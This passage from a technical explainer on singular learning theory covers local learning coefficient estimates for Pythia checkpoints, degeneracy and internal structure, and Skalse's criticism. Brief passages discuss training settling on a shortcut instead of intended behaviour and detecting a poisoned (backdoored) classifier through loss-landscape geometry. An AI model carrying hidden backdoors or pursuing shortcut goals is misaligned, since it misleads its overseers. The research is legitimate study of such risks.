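In every model for which they show a fit, the critical n_q rose linearly with the estimated LLC over a range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. As expected, checkpoints with a higher estimate needed finer rounding. At one point in their conclusion, they describe such checkpoints as "less resistant to compression", which is the opposite of what they found.

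The R² excludes some checkpoints, which the plots show as faint points, and the text gives no rule for choosing them. For the models with 14 million and 70 million weights, the checkpoint at step 90,000 is missing altogether because the quantisation algorithm failed on it. The results support a linear relationship over part of training and a looser, mostly increasing one over the rest.

### Levels or bits

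The fits treat the number of levels, n_q, as linear in λ, but in the formula the logarithm of n_q is linear in λ. Urdshals and colleagues nevertheless say the formula predicts the straight lines. An exponential curve looks straight over a short enough range, so an R² of 0.98 for a linear fit doesn't rule out a logarithmic relationship. A direct test would compare both fits on the same checkpoints.

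The slope is a more serious problem. Suppose the LLC of a model with a billion weights rises by 100 during training. At ε = 0.5, the formula predicts that each weight will need another ten-millionth of a bit (100 divided by a billion), so the critical number of levels would hardly change. Even if λ rose from zero to its maximum of d/2, the predicted number of levels would rise only by a factor of √2, provided that the omitted constants stayed the same. Urdshals and colleagues report LLC estimates in the hundreds for all these models. Those estimates are too small for the formula to predict a visible rise in n_q, so the observed relationship needs another explanation.

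### What else changes during training

The LLC estimate and the critical n_q could be correlated simply because both change during training. When Urdshals and colleagues plot the critical n_q against the training step, the plot looks much the same as the one against the LLC estimate, because the estimate rises smoothly with the step in all but the three smallest models. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training would also correlate strongly with the critical n_q.

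Another Pythia study suggests how much a shared trend can contribute to a correlation. On a bracket-matching task, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* compared the Fisher trace (the sum of the curvatures) of each of 144 Pythia-1B components with the effect of removing that component. The median rank correlation over training was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints still had a correlation of 0.51 after the same adjustment. Urdshals and colleagues could apply both tests to the LLC and the critical n_q.

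A more specific possible explanation is that the sampler explores much worse networks than those quantisation produces. With nβ = 30, an LLC estimate of 100 means that the sampler raised the average loss by 3.3 nats, and an estimate of 300 means a rise of 10. If these are nats per token, as usual, a rise of 10 is close to total failure, because guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. The rounding tests stop at a rise of 0.5 nats.

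If the sampler damages every checkpoint so badly that the sampled loss is always about the same, the estimate rises whenever training lowers the loss, because it is 30 times the gap between the sampled loss and the trained network's loss. The linear fits would then show that models with lower loss need finer rounding. That may well be true, and it would be useful to know, but it wouldn't involve the LLC. Plotting the critical n_q against the training loss would help separate the two explanations.

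*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In Pythia-1B, standard sampler settings moved each weight by several times its typical size. A pull toward the trained weights that was strong enough to preserve the model's predictions was also so strong that the loss had no effect on the samples.

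### Other kinds of compression

Urdshals and colleagues repeated the comparison with other ways of compressing or damaging the models, using the same tolerance of 0.5:

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Quantisation with the best clipping range | Critical n_q rises, linearly over selected checkpoints |
| Quantisation without clipping | Critical n_q rises, but less linearly |
| Factorisation of weight matrices | The share of weights needed mostly rises |
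| Noise in proportion to each weight | The tolerated noise mostly falls |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removal of attention heads | Loss curves too uneven to compare |

Factorisation replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but keeping only its 100 largest components takes about 200,000 numbers. Urdshals and colleagues factorised selected layers, excluding the first and last and never choosing two in a row. For Pythia-6.9B, the share of weights needed levelled off late in training while the LLC estimate kept rising. They note that by then this model's loss curve bent at a rise of 1 to 1.5 nats, so a tolerance of 0.5 may no longer have been suitable. In the smallest models, the share always stayed close to 1 because most of the weights are in the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors,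 which the method does not factorise.

To remove attention heads, they set randomly chosen heads to zero, then retrained the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. Retraining lets the remaining heads partly compensate for the missing ones, so the result depends on more than the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

The two noise tests are the most informative of these. SGLD's pull penalises a shift of 0.01 equally in every weight, so adding noise of the same size to every weight most closely matches what the estimator does. That test showed no clear relationship with the LLC, but the test with proportional noise showed one. Urdshals and colleagues think this is because the weights change size during training. Quantisation isn't affected in the same way, since doubling every weight also doubles the clipping range and leaves the number of levels unchanged.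 The LLC estimate does depend on the size of the weights, because γ stayed fixed.

### How far the estimates may be from the true values

Urdshals and colleagues name two main limitations: the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings, and they likely differ from the true LLC. They consider values in the hundreds unrealistic for models with up to billions of weights. By the theorem, with λ = 300 and 100 million contexts, the leading term of the excess length is about 8,000 bits. Unless the bounded term is huge, describing the model would then take only about a kilobyte, which is implausibly little for 6.9 billion weights.

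Urdshals and colleagues also found that the inverse temperature affects the estimates, although in theory its effect should cancel out. Chen and Murfet (2025) prove that it acts like a resolution setting, and that sampling at a given temperature ignores finer detail in the loss. Urdshals and colleagues hope this doesn't matter when they compare checkpoints of the same model at the same settings.

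In the Pythia experiment, the curvature cut-off γ/(nβ) is 10. With n = 100 million and the theoretical β of 1/log n, the cut-off would be about 0.00006. The estimates therefore leave out most directions with curvatures between these two values, and nobody has measured how many such directions the full models have.

The curvatures of Pythia-1B's components suggest that there could be many. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* calculated them without SGLD and found no gap between constrained and free directions. The count kept growing as the ratio of the loss's influence to the pull's increased. At the high end of the range, it grew as roughly the 0.6 power of that ratio, so a hundredfold increase multiplied the count by about 16.

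The same study measured how much the loss's fourth-order terms contribute in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly unchanged. These terms typically changed the count by about 0.03%. In that region, the estimate was almost exactly the soft count of curvatures from MacKay's formula, and singular learning theory added very little. The study covers single components on one artificial task, so a whole model on ordinary text could behave differently.

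### Fine-tuning in a few dimensions

Another well-known result gives large language models a small effective dimension. Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021) studied fine-tuning, in which a network that has already learned from general text trains further on a specific task. They restricted the changes in the weights to a random low-dimensional subspace and measured the intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of dimensions that achieves 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, 200 dimensions were enough on a paraphrase recognition task.

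The intrinsic dimension describes how easily training can reach a good solution from a given starting point, while the LLC describes the loss around that solution. A pretrained network that already performs a task well needs no fine-tuning, so its intrinsic dimension for that task is zero, regardless of its LLC.

The intrinsic dimension and the LLC are more closely related when training starts from random weights. If the good solutions form a flat surface defined by k independent constraints, a random subspace usually meets it only when the subspace has at least k dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is then k, and the LLC is k/2 for a quadratic loss. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so a low intrinsic dimension there is weak evidence of how many directions the pretraining loss constrains. Urdshals and colleagues state that their theory doesn't yet explain abilities gained through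 fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Larger models

Among the studies listed in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, the largest model with LLC estimates is Pythia-6.9B. The paper also cites work on a reward model with 9 billion weights, but that work's title mentions susceptibilities, not the LLC.

The main obstacle to measuring larger models seems to be sampling rather than computing power. One estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 graphics processor. A larger model would need more memory and time, but it would also need a sampler that stays where the model still works while still responding to the loss. In Pythia-1B, no standard setting achieved both. That study's alternative, computing the curvatures directly, has so far covered one component at a time.

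## Does a low coefficient leave internal structure loose, or shape it?

A low local learning coefficient means that many changes to a network's weights barely affect its loss. Some researchers conclude that training leaves the network's internal structure largely undetermined. Others conclude that this insensitivity, called degeneracy, influences which solution the network learns, so its internal structure reflects the data. Both can be true of the same network, because the first view concerns the weights around one solution and the second concerns which solution training reaches.

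### The case for loose internals

Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* that the Hessian of a trained deep network generally has a rank far below the number of weights. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) quotes his statement that in singular models "the role of the parameter is not uniquely determined". He concludes that a designer can't tell from the weights whether the model has learned what the designer intended.

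In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues make the more limited claim that degeneracy is a central obstacle to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to work out from a network's weights and activations (the values its units take on a given input) which algorithms the network uses. For example, an attention head uses two matrices to copy information, and only their product affects the output. If the vectors inside the head have 64 entries, 64² or 4,096 weight directions change the two matrices without changing the product. Two heads that do the same thing can therefore have very different weights.

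Bushnaq and colleagues think that degeneracy hides a network's internal structure. They propose rewriting the network in a form that stays the same along its free directions, and conjecture that this form would need only as many parameters as the effective parameter count. They show that fully connected ReLU networks can be rewritten in a sparser form, where each reduction in the effective parameter count from two common kinds of degeneracy gives at least one pair of variables in neighbouring layers that don't interact. A more degenerate network could be easier to understand after this rewriting.

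They also argue that the ordinary LLC is the wrong measure for this purpose. If a network's loss isn't the best possible, another network can have the same average loss by doing better on some examples and worse on others. The LLC can then treat weight changes as unconstrained even though they alter the function. They replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and the original one on the training inputs. This loss is zero at the trained weights even if training stopped early. Its LLC is at least as high as that of the training loss, because keeping every output the same is stricter than keeping the average loss the same.

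Bushnaq and colleagues also measure the exponent at a chosen tolerance instead of in the limit of zero tolerance. Suppose a weight w has the loss 0.01w² + w⁴. The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. The exponent is close to 1/4 at tolerances well above 0.0001 and close to 1/2 at tolerances well below it. How loose a network is therefore depends on how much two functions must differ before they count as different. They leave the choice of tolerance open, but suggest that researchers comparing networks trained with different random seeds could use the variation between those networks to set it.

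The premise that most directions are free is also uncertain for real networks. For example, the sampler's count of about 2,000 for the MNIST classifier did not rule out gentle curvature in the other 99.9% of directions.

### The case that degeneracy shapes structure

In Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' account, patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape guides training, and training builds the internal structure that determines how the network behaves on new inputs. They agree that many weight settings can fit the training data equally well, and think this makes the choice between them important, because networks with equal loss can use different algorithms and so behave differently on new inputs.

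When data are limited, the Bayesian posterior can prefer a simpler solution, one with a lower LLC, to a more accurate one. This is called internal model selection. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply it to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what a person wants. The intended behaviour may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that works on most training inputs needs fewer effective parameters. Training could then settle on the shortcut, even if only the intended behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss.

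The regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues approached a general solution before they specialised, which has been cited as a sign that gradient descent can behave like the posterior. So has a 2018 result of Saxe and colleagues that deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. The results of Wang and colleagues on small transformers also support this view, since attention heads with similar functions had similar LLC curves.

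This evidence is stronger support for the claim that data shape structure than for the claim that they do so through degeneracy. In a deep linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent amplifies strong patterns faster than weak ones, which explains the order of learning without reference to volume. Some of the regression transformers also kept the general solution after the posterior should have shifted away from it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the weights gradient descent finds aren't necessarily the most probable ones.

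*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a further objection that applies even to Bayesian learning. For a fixed network, Watanabe's approximation becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit, and it then relies on exact singularities. With a realistic amount of data, the error in a network with many weights could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. Someone comparing two LLCs could then pick the wrong solution.

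Bushnaq and colleagues argue that degeneracy could favour modularity. Suppose a network consists of two modules that share no variables. A free direction in one module stays free whatever happens in the other, so their free directions add up. If the modules interact, their free directions can interfere. In the simplest example, the surface x²y², each weight is free only while the other is zero. The effective parameter count is therefore 1, compared with 0 if both weights were free independently. Other things being equal, a modular network should have a lower LLC.

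They also estimate how much a connection between modules adds to the coefficient. At a tolerance ε, a connection with a weight of √ε or less adds nothing, and above that the amount grows with the logarithm of the weight. If ε is 0.0001, a connection of weight 0.01 adds nothing, and one of weight 0.1 adds half as much as one of weight 1. Two connections of weight 0.1 therefore add as much as one of weight 1. This assumes that the connections impose independent constraints of similar size.

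The argument is heuristic. Its main gap, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, is that it leaves out the free directions that involve the weights between modules, and nobody has shown how much these contribute. Non-modular solutions could also be so much more common than modular ones that the solution with the lowest LLC is usually non-modular.

### What can change along a flat direction

A flat direction leaves internal structure loose only if something about the mechanism changes along it. Some flat directions are symmetries, which leave the network's output unchanged on every possible input. Examples include offsetting changes to paired matrices in an attention head, and scaling a ReLU unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor. If the inputs to a deep linear network vary in all dimensions, its weights can change a lot along paths of constant minimum loss,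 but no such path changes the network's overall map.

Other directions are flat because part of the network is unused on the training data. Suppose the activations of a layer of 100 units vary in only 60 dimensions on the training data, and the layer feeds another 100 units. Then 40 × 100, or 4,000, weight directions have no effect on the training outputs, but they can affect the output when a new input produces activations outside those 60 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay pushes the unused weights towards zero, so that this unfamiliar variation does not affect the output. The weights attached to always-blank pixels in a digit classifier are unconstrained for the same reason, as are the three weights of the unused sixth feature in the autoencoder's 5-gon.

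Flat directions also arise when two ReLU units in a layer are active on exactly the same training inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues call such units synchronised. We can mix their incoming weights in positive proportions and undo the mixture in their outgoing weights. The layer's effect on the training data stays the same, but each unit now responds to a different combination of inputs. Ten synchronised units can have 100 (10²) free directions, compared with 10 for units that can only change scale. A description of what one of these units detects is therefore partly arbitrary, but a description of the whole group is not. On a new input, one unit may be active while another is not, and then the mixture can change the layer's output.

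Finally, a flat direction can replace one mechanism with another. Suppose a network contains two algorithms, g₁ and g₂, that give the same answers on all training inputs, and that its output is a·g₁(x) + b·g₂(x). If the answers have a mean square of 1 and the noise has variance 1, the excess loss is

½(a + b − 1)².

This is zero along the line a + b = 1. At (1, 0) the network uses only g₁, and at (0, 1) it uses only g₂. If g₁ and g₂ were the two bracket algorithms, Nested and Equal-Count, a network could move from rejecting the omitted sequences to accepting them without changing its training loss.

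The LLC can't distinguish this case from a harmless symmetry, such as the earlier example of a ReLU unit with incoming weight a, outgoing weight b and excess loss ½(ab − 1)². That loss and ½(a + b − 1)² each have one constrained direction and one free direction, so λ is 1/2 for both. Their Hessians also match at (1, 1), where ½(ab − 1)² is zero and its Hessian has all four entries equal to 1. The Hessian of ½(a + b − 1)² is that same matrix everywhere. The behavioural loss doesn't help either if it uses only the training inputs, because g₁ and g₂ agree on them.

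The LLC does respond to some internal changes. In the layer-normalisation example, a path of constant loss led from a point with an LLC of 50 to one with an LLC of 1, and the network computed the same function all along it. A difference in LLC therefore shows that two points differ in local geometry, but their mechanisms may differ even when their LLCs are equal.

Because the LLC is computed from the loss averaged over the data, it also can't distinguish directions that are constrained on every input from directions that are constrained on only some. Suppose one network has a single mechanism that constrains 1,000 directions on every input. Another has ten mechanisms, each of which constrains 100 directions on its own tenth of the inputs. If the loss is quadratic in all these directions, both networks have an LLC of 500. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes attribution-based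 parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components and finds which ones can be removed on which inputs, so it detects directions that are flat for only part of the data. The data-refined LLC of Wang and colleagues also measures flatness on part of the data, but researchers have to choose that part in advance.

### One neighbourhood and many solutions

The LLC describes the neighbourhood of one minimum, so it doesn't measure how many other minima there are. A hidden layer of 100 units has 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, orderings that compute the same function. Most of these copies are far apart in weight space, so they don't affect each other's LLC. Separate solutions with the same LLC can also compute different functions. In the six-feature autoencoder, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon both have an LLC of 8.5, but only the 6-gon represents all six features.

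A neural network is identifiable to the extent that its function determines its weights. Lau and colleagues suggest that the LLC can measure how identifiable a network is near a particular weight setting. Because this measure is local, a solution can be tightly constrained in its own neighbourhood and still be one of many, while a broad valley may contain a single mechanism throughout.

If there are k separate, equally good copies of a solution, their total Bayesian weight is k times that of one copy, and their free energy is lower by log k. The log k term doesn't grow with the amount of data, so it is not one of the leading terms in Watanabe's formula.

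Suppose mechanism A occurs in one region with an LLC of 500, and mechanism B occurs in a million regions with an LLC of 501 each, all with equal losses and volume constants. With 1,000 examples, B has 1,000 times as much weight as A. With a million examples they have equal weight, and with a billion A has 1,000 times as much as B. Judging by the LLC alone, we would expect A to have more weight at every sample size.

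Real networks vary in how much freedom they have at this level. On the same bracket data, some random seeds led to Nested and others to Equal-Count, but all five of Hoogland and colleagues' small language models went through the same first four stages. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues (2024) to support the idea that learned algorithms reflect the world more than the particular model, and Chughtai and colleagues (2023) for a contrasting view.

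### Networks that agree only on the training distribution

Essential uniqueness only requires optimal weight settings to give the same answers on the training distribution. The toy network with two algorithms satisfies it because every point on the line a + b = 1 gives the same answers to every training input. Its answers to other inputs can still vary along the line.

The problem may be worse for real data, because essential uniqueness may fail. Two equally good networks can then disagree even on ordinary inputs.

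*From SLT to AIT* derives a bound on the error of Bayesian learning that doesn't require new inputs to come from the training distribution. AIT stands for algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of computer programs. Any weight setting can serve as the reference for the bound, and the settings whose log probabilities stay within a tolerance of the reference's on every possible input form a region around it. The learner's total error is at most the sum of three terms: the reference network's total error, an allowance for the tolerance on each example, and the number of bits needed to specify the region.

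The ordinary LLC instead uses the region of settings whose average error on the training distribution is close to the best. Requiring agreement on every input is stricter, so the region that meets this requirement is usually smaller and takes more bits to specify. *From SLT to AIT* leaves open how much smaller it is in practice, whether its volume also follows a power law, and whether SGLD could estimate the exponent.

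If such an exponent exists, comparing it with the ordinary LLC would help classify flat directions. For the symmetry ab = 1, requiring agreement on all inputs still leaves one direction free, so the effective parameter count stays at 1. For the line a + b = 1, inputs on which g₁ and g₂ differ would fix both weights, raising the count from 1 to 2. The comparison would have to put both exponents on the same scale, because for small changes the KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the change in log probability. An exponent based on log probabilities would therefore be about twice as large for the same constraints.

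### Skalse's criticism

A preference for a low LLC would be more useful if it were also a preference for simple functions. Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't establish this link. A network with 500,000 weights can learn from 50,000 MNIST images and do well on new ones, even though it could also express many functions that fit those images and fail on others. Skalse explains this by saying that neural networks favour simple functions, but why they do so is an open question.

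Skalse thinks singular learning theory can't answer that question, because it applies to almost any way of turning weights into functions. Its theorems show that a Bayesian learner favours weights with a low coefficient. Whether those weights compute simple functions depends on the model, and one can construct models in which they don't. The theory also guarantees low prediction error in the limit of infinite data, but this doesn't answer the question either, since classical theory already explains why models generalise with enough data.

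Skalse doesn't object to the theory's use of Bayesian learning, and regards gradient descent as similar to Bayesian sampling in practice. The criticism is therefore separate from the doubts about whether training follows the posterior, and would apply even if training followed it exactly.

Skalse illustrates the argument with a 15-weight model that computes polynomials of degree four. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. If the only data point is (1, 1), the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it perfectly. According to Skalse, the solution with the lowest local learning coefficient is a complex one, because more weight directions leave it unchanged.

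The exponents don't support this example. With one data point, the prediction changes in proportion to the constant term, so the loss is quadratic in exactly one direction at every solution and λ is always 1/2. With enough data to determine the polynomial, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one per coefficient. The errors involve separate weights, so their exponents add. Each exponent is 1/2, because the square of a product has an exponent of 1/2 however many weights it contains, as with x²y². So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. Only the multiplicity differs. Its maximum is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the simpler function.

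### The reply of Lau and colleagues

The criticism doesn't depend on the polynomial example, and Lau and colleagues construct a model in which it holds. They distinguish the complexity of a function for a particular model, which the LLC measures, from complexity that doesn't depend on a model. An example of the latter is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1:

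f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as one that returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a complex one, such as a random lookup table.

If f₂, the lookup table, is the true function, the best weight is 0. Near it, the model's error is proportional to w⁸, so the excess loss is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. If f₁, the simple function, is the true function, the best weight is 1. Near it, 1 − w⁸ is approximately 8(1 − w), so the excess loss is quadratic in 1 − w and λ is 1/2. The effective parameter count, 2λ, is therefore 1/8 for the lookup table and 1 for the simple function.

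The range of weights also favors the lookup table, f₂, over the simple function, f₁. The share of f₁ in the output stays below 1% for all w up to about 0.56, more than half the range. The share of f₂ falls below 1% only when w is above about 0.9987, or 0.13% of the range. A random weight is thus about 450 times as likely to give a close copy of f₂ as of f₁. If f₁ is true and fits better by 0.1 nats per example, about 61 examples balance these odds, and more data can overcome them.

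Lau and colleagues concede that the LLC isn't a model-independent measure of simplicity, and that a bias towards a low LLC can't by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. They agree with Skalse that this explanation would be circular, since it would only say that models tend to learn what they can easily represent.

They also call their example contrived. Its weight only blends two ready-made functions, whereas a neural network's weights define the algorithm itself and so seem more like source code. They think the LLC of neural networks could therefore be partly independent of the model, but offer this as a direction for future work.

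Daniel Murfet, one of the paper's authors, separated two questions in a discussion below Skalse's post. The first is how a model can generalise at all when it has more parameters than its data seem to justify, and he thinks the theory comes close to answering it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. He said the theory gives no deep reason for this, and Skalse agreed that this stated the criticism accurately.

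Murfet still sees progress on the second question, because the theory breaks the expected error into parts. For a Bayesian learner that uses one random draw from the posterior, the error is roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is the loss at the solution and ν is the singular fluctuation, another constant from Watanabe's theory. One can then ask why natural data lead to low values of L₀, λ and ν in neural networks. Murfet expects the theory to be more useful, at least for now, for understanding sudden changes in training and the structures that emerge.

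Skalse prefers an explanation based directly on how weights map to functions. On this account, a random draw of weights produces a function of Kolmogorov complexity K with probability roughly 2^(−K), and training resembles a random choice among the weights that fit the data. Training then tends to produce simple functions because far more weight settings compute them. Skalse also expects a low LLC to go with simplicity in neural networks, so the disagreement is mainly about what explains the preference for simple functions.

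*From SLT to AIT* makes this more precise by asking which architectures make random weights behave like random short programs. It suggests that polynomials probably don't. Transformers that write out intermediate steps are a natural candidate because they can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory, but proving this for them turned out to be harder than expected.

Skalse's criticism doesn't rule out the view that a low coefficient shapes internal structure, because that view doesn't require the favoured solution to be simple. In the one-weight model, degeneracy strongly influences the outcome and favours the lookup table. But predicting a network's structure from its LLC also requires knowing which mechanisms its architecture makes easy to represent.

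### Experiments that would separate the readings

The most direct test of the loose reading would be to move a trained network along its flat directions. At each step, researchers would check that the training outputs stay the same, test the network on inputs unlike the training data, and examine the mechanism, for instance by removing components. The possible results differ by the kind of direction:

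| Kind of flat direction | Outputs on unfamiliar inputs | Mechanism on training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Unchanged | Same, in different coordinates |
| Unused capacity | May change | Same |
| Synchronised units | May change | Same for the group, different for single units |
| Exchange of algorithms | Change where the algorithms differ | Different |

The bracket task is well suited to this because the omitted sequences show which algorithm a network uses. Researchers could search for a path of constant training loss from an Equal-Count network to a Nested one. If one exists, the training loss does not determine which algorithm a network uses within that connected region. If every path the search finds crosses higher loss, each algorithm may be fixed locally, and which one a network learns would depend on the region training reaches. Researchers would first have to match the hidden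 units of the two networks, since a loss barrier can separate networks with identical mechanisms if their units are ordered differently.

In large networks, such a test also needs a tolerance for how flat a direction must be, because the curvatures measured in Pythia-1B showed no gap between constrained and free directions. Without a tolerance, moving far along nearly flat directions could add up to a real change in the outputs.

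To test whether a low coefficient shapes internal structure, researchers would need to change the degeneracy of one solution while keeping the data and the available functions the same. They could replace a weight w with the cube of a new weight u. The network can still compute the same functions, but a loss of w² becomes u⁶, which lowers that weight's contribution to the LLC from 1/2 to 1/6. If degeneracy determines which solution training finds, solutions with w = 0 should become more common. However, the change also makes the gradient very small near u = 0, so gradient descent might get stuck there. Running a Bayesian sampler on the same network would show how much of the effect comes from volume rather than from the small gradient.

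The closest existing experiment is in *Patterning*, and its outcomes shifted as predicted. But Wang and Murfet changed the LLCs by changing the training data, which could have affected training in other ways.

The readings also imply different results for networks with the same training loss. If low LLCs leave mechanisms loose, networks with lower LLCs should differ more from one another internally, even after symmetries are removed. If degeneracy selects a particular solution, they should be more alike. Grokking could test this, because the estimated LLC falls while the training loss barely changes. One could compare networks trained from different random seeds when the estimate peaks and again at the end of training.

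Some results suggest that part of a network is loose and part is fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues cite transformers trained on modular addition in which removing certain parts improves the loss. They interpret such networks as a core algorithm plus noise that varies with the weights.

The local volume of Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned image classifier distinguished it from a normal network, even on images where the two behaved almost identically. Local geometry can therefore contain information about a network that its training outputs don't reveal. The experiment compared only two networks and measured volume, so it doesn't establish whether the LLC would have shown the same difference.
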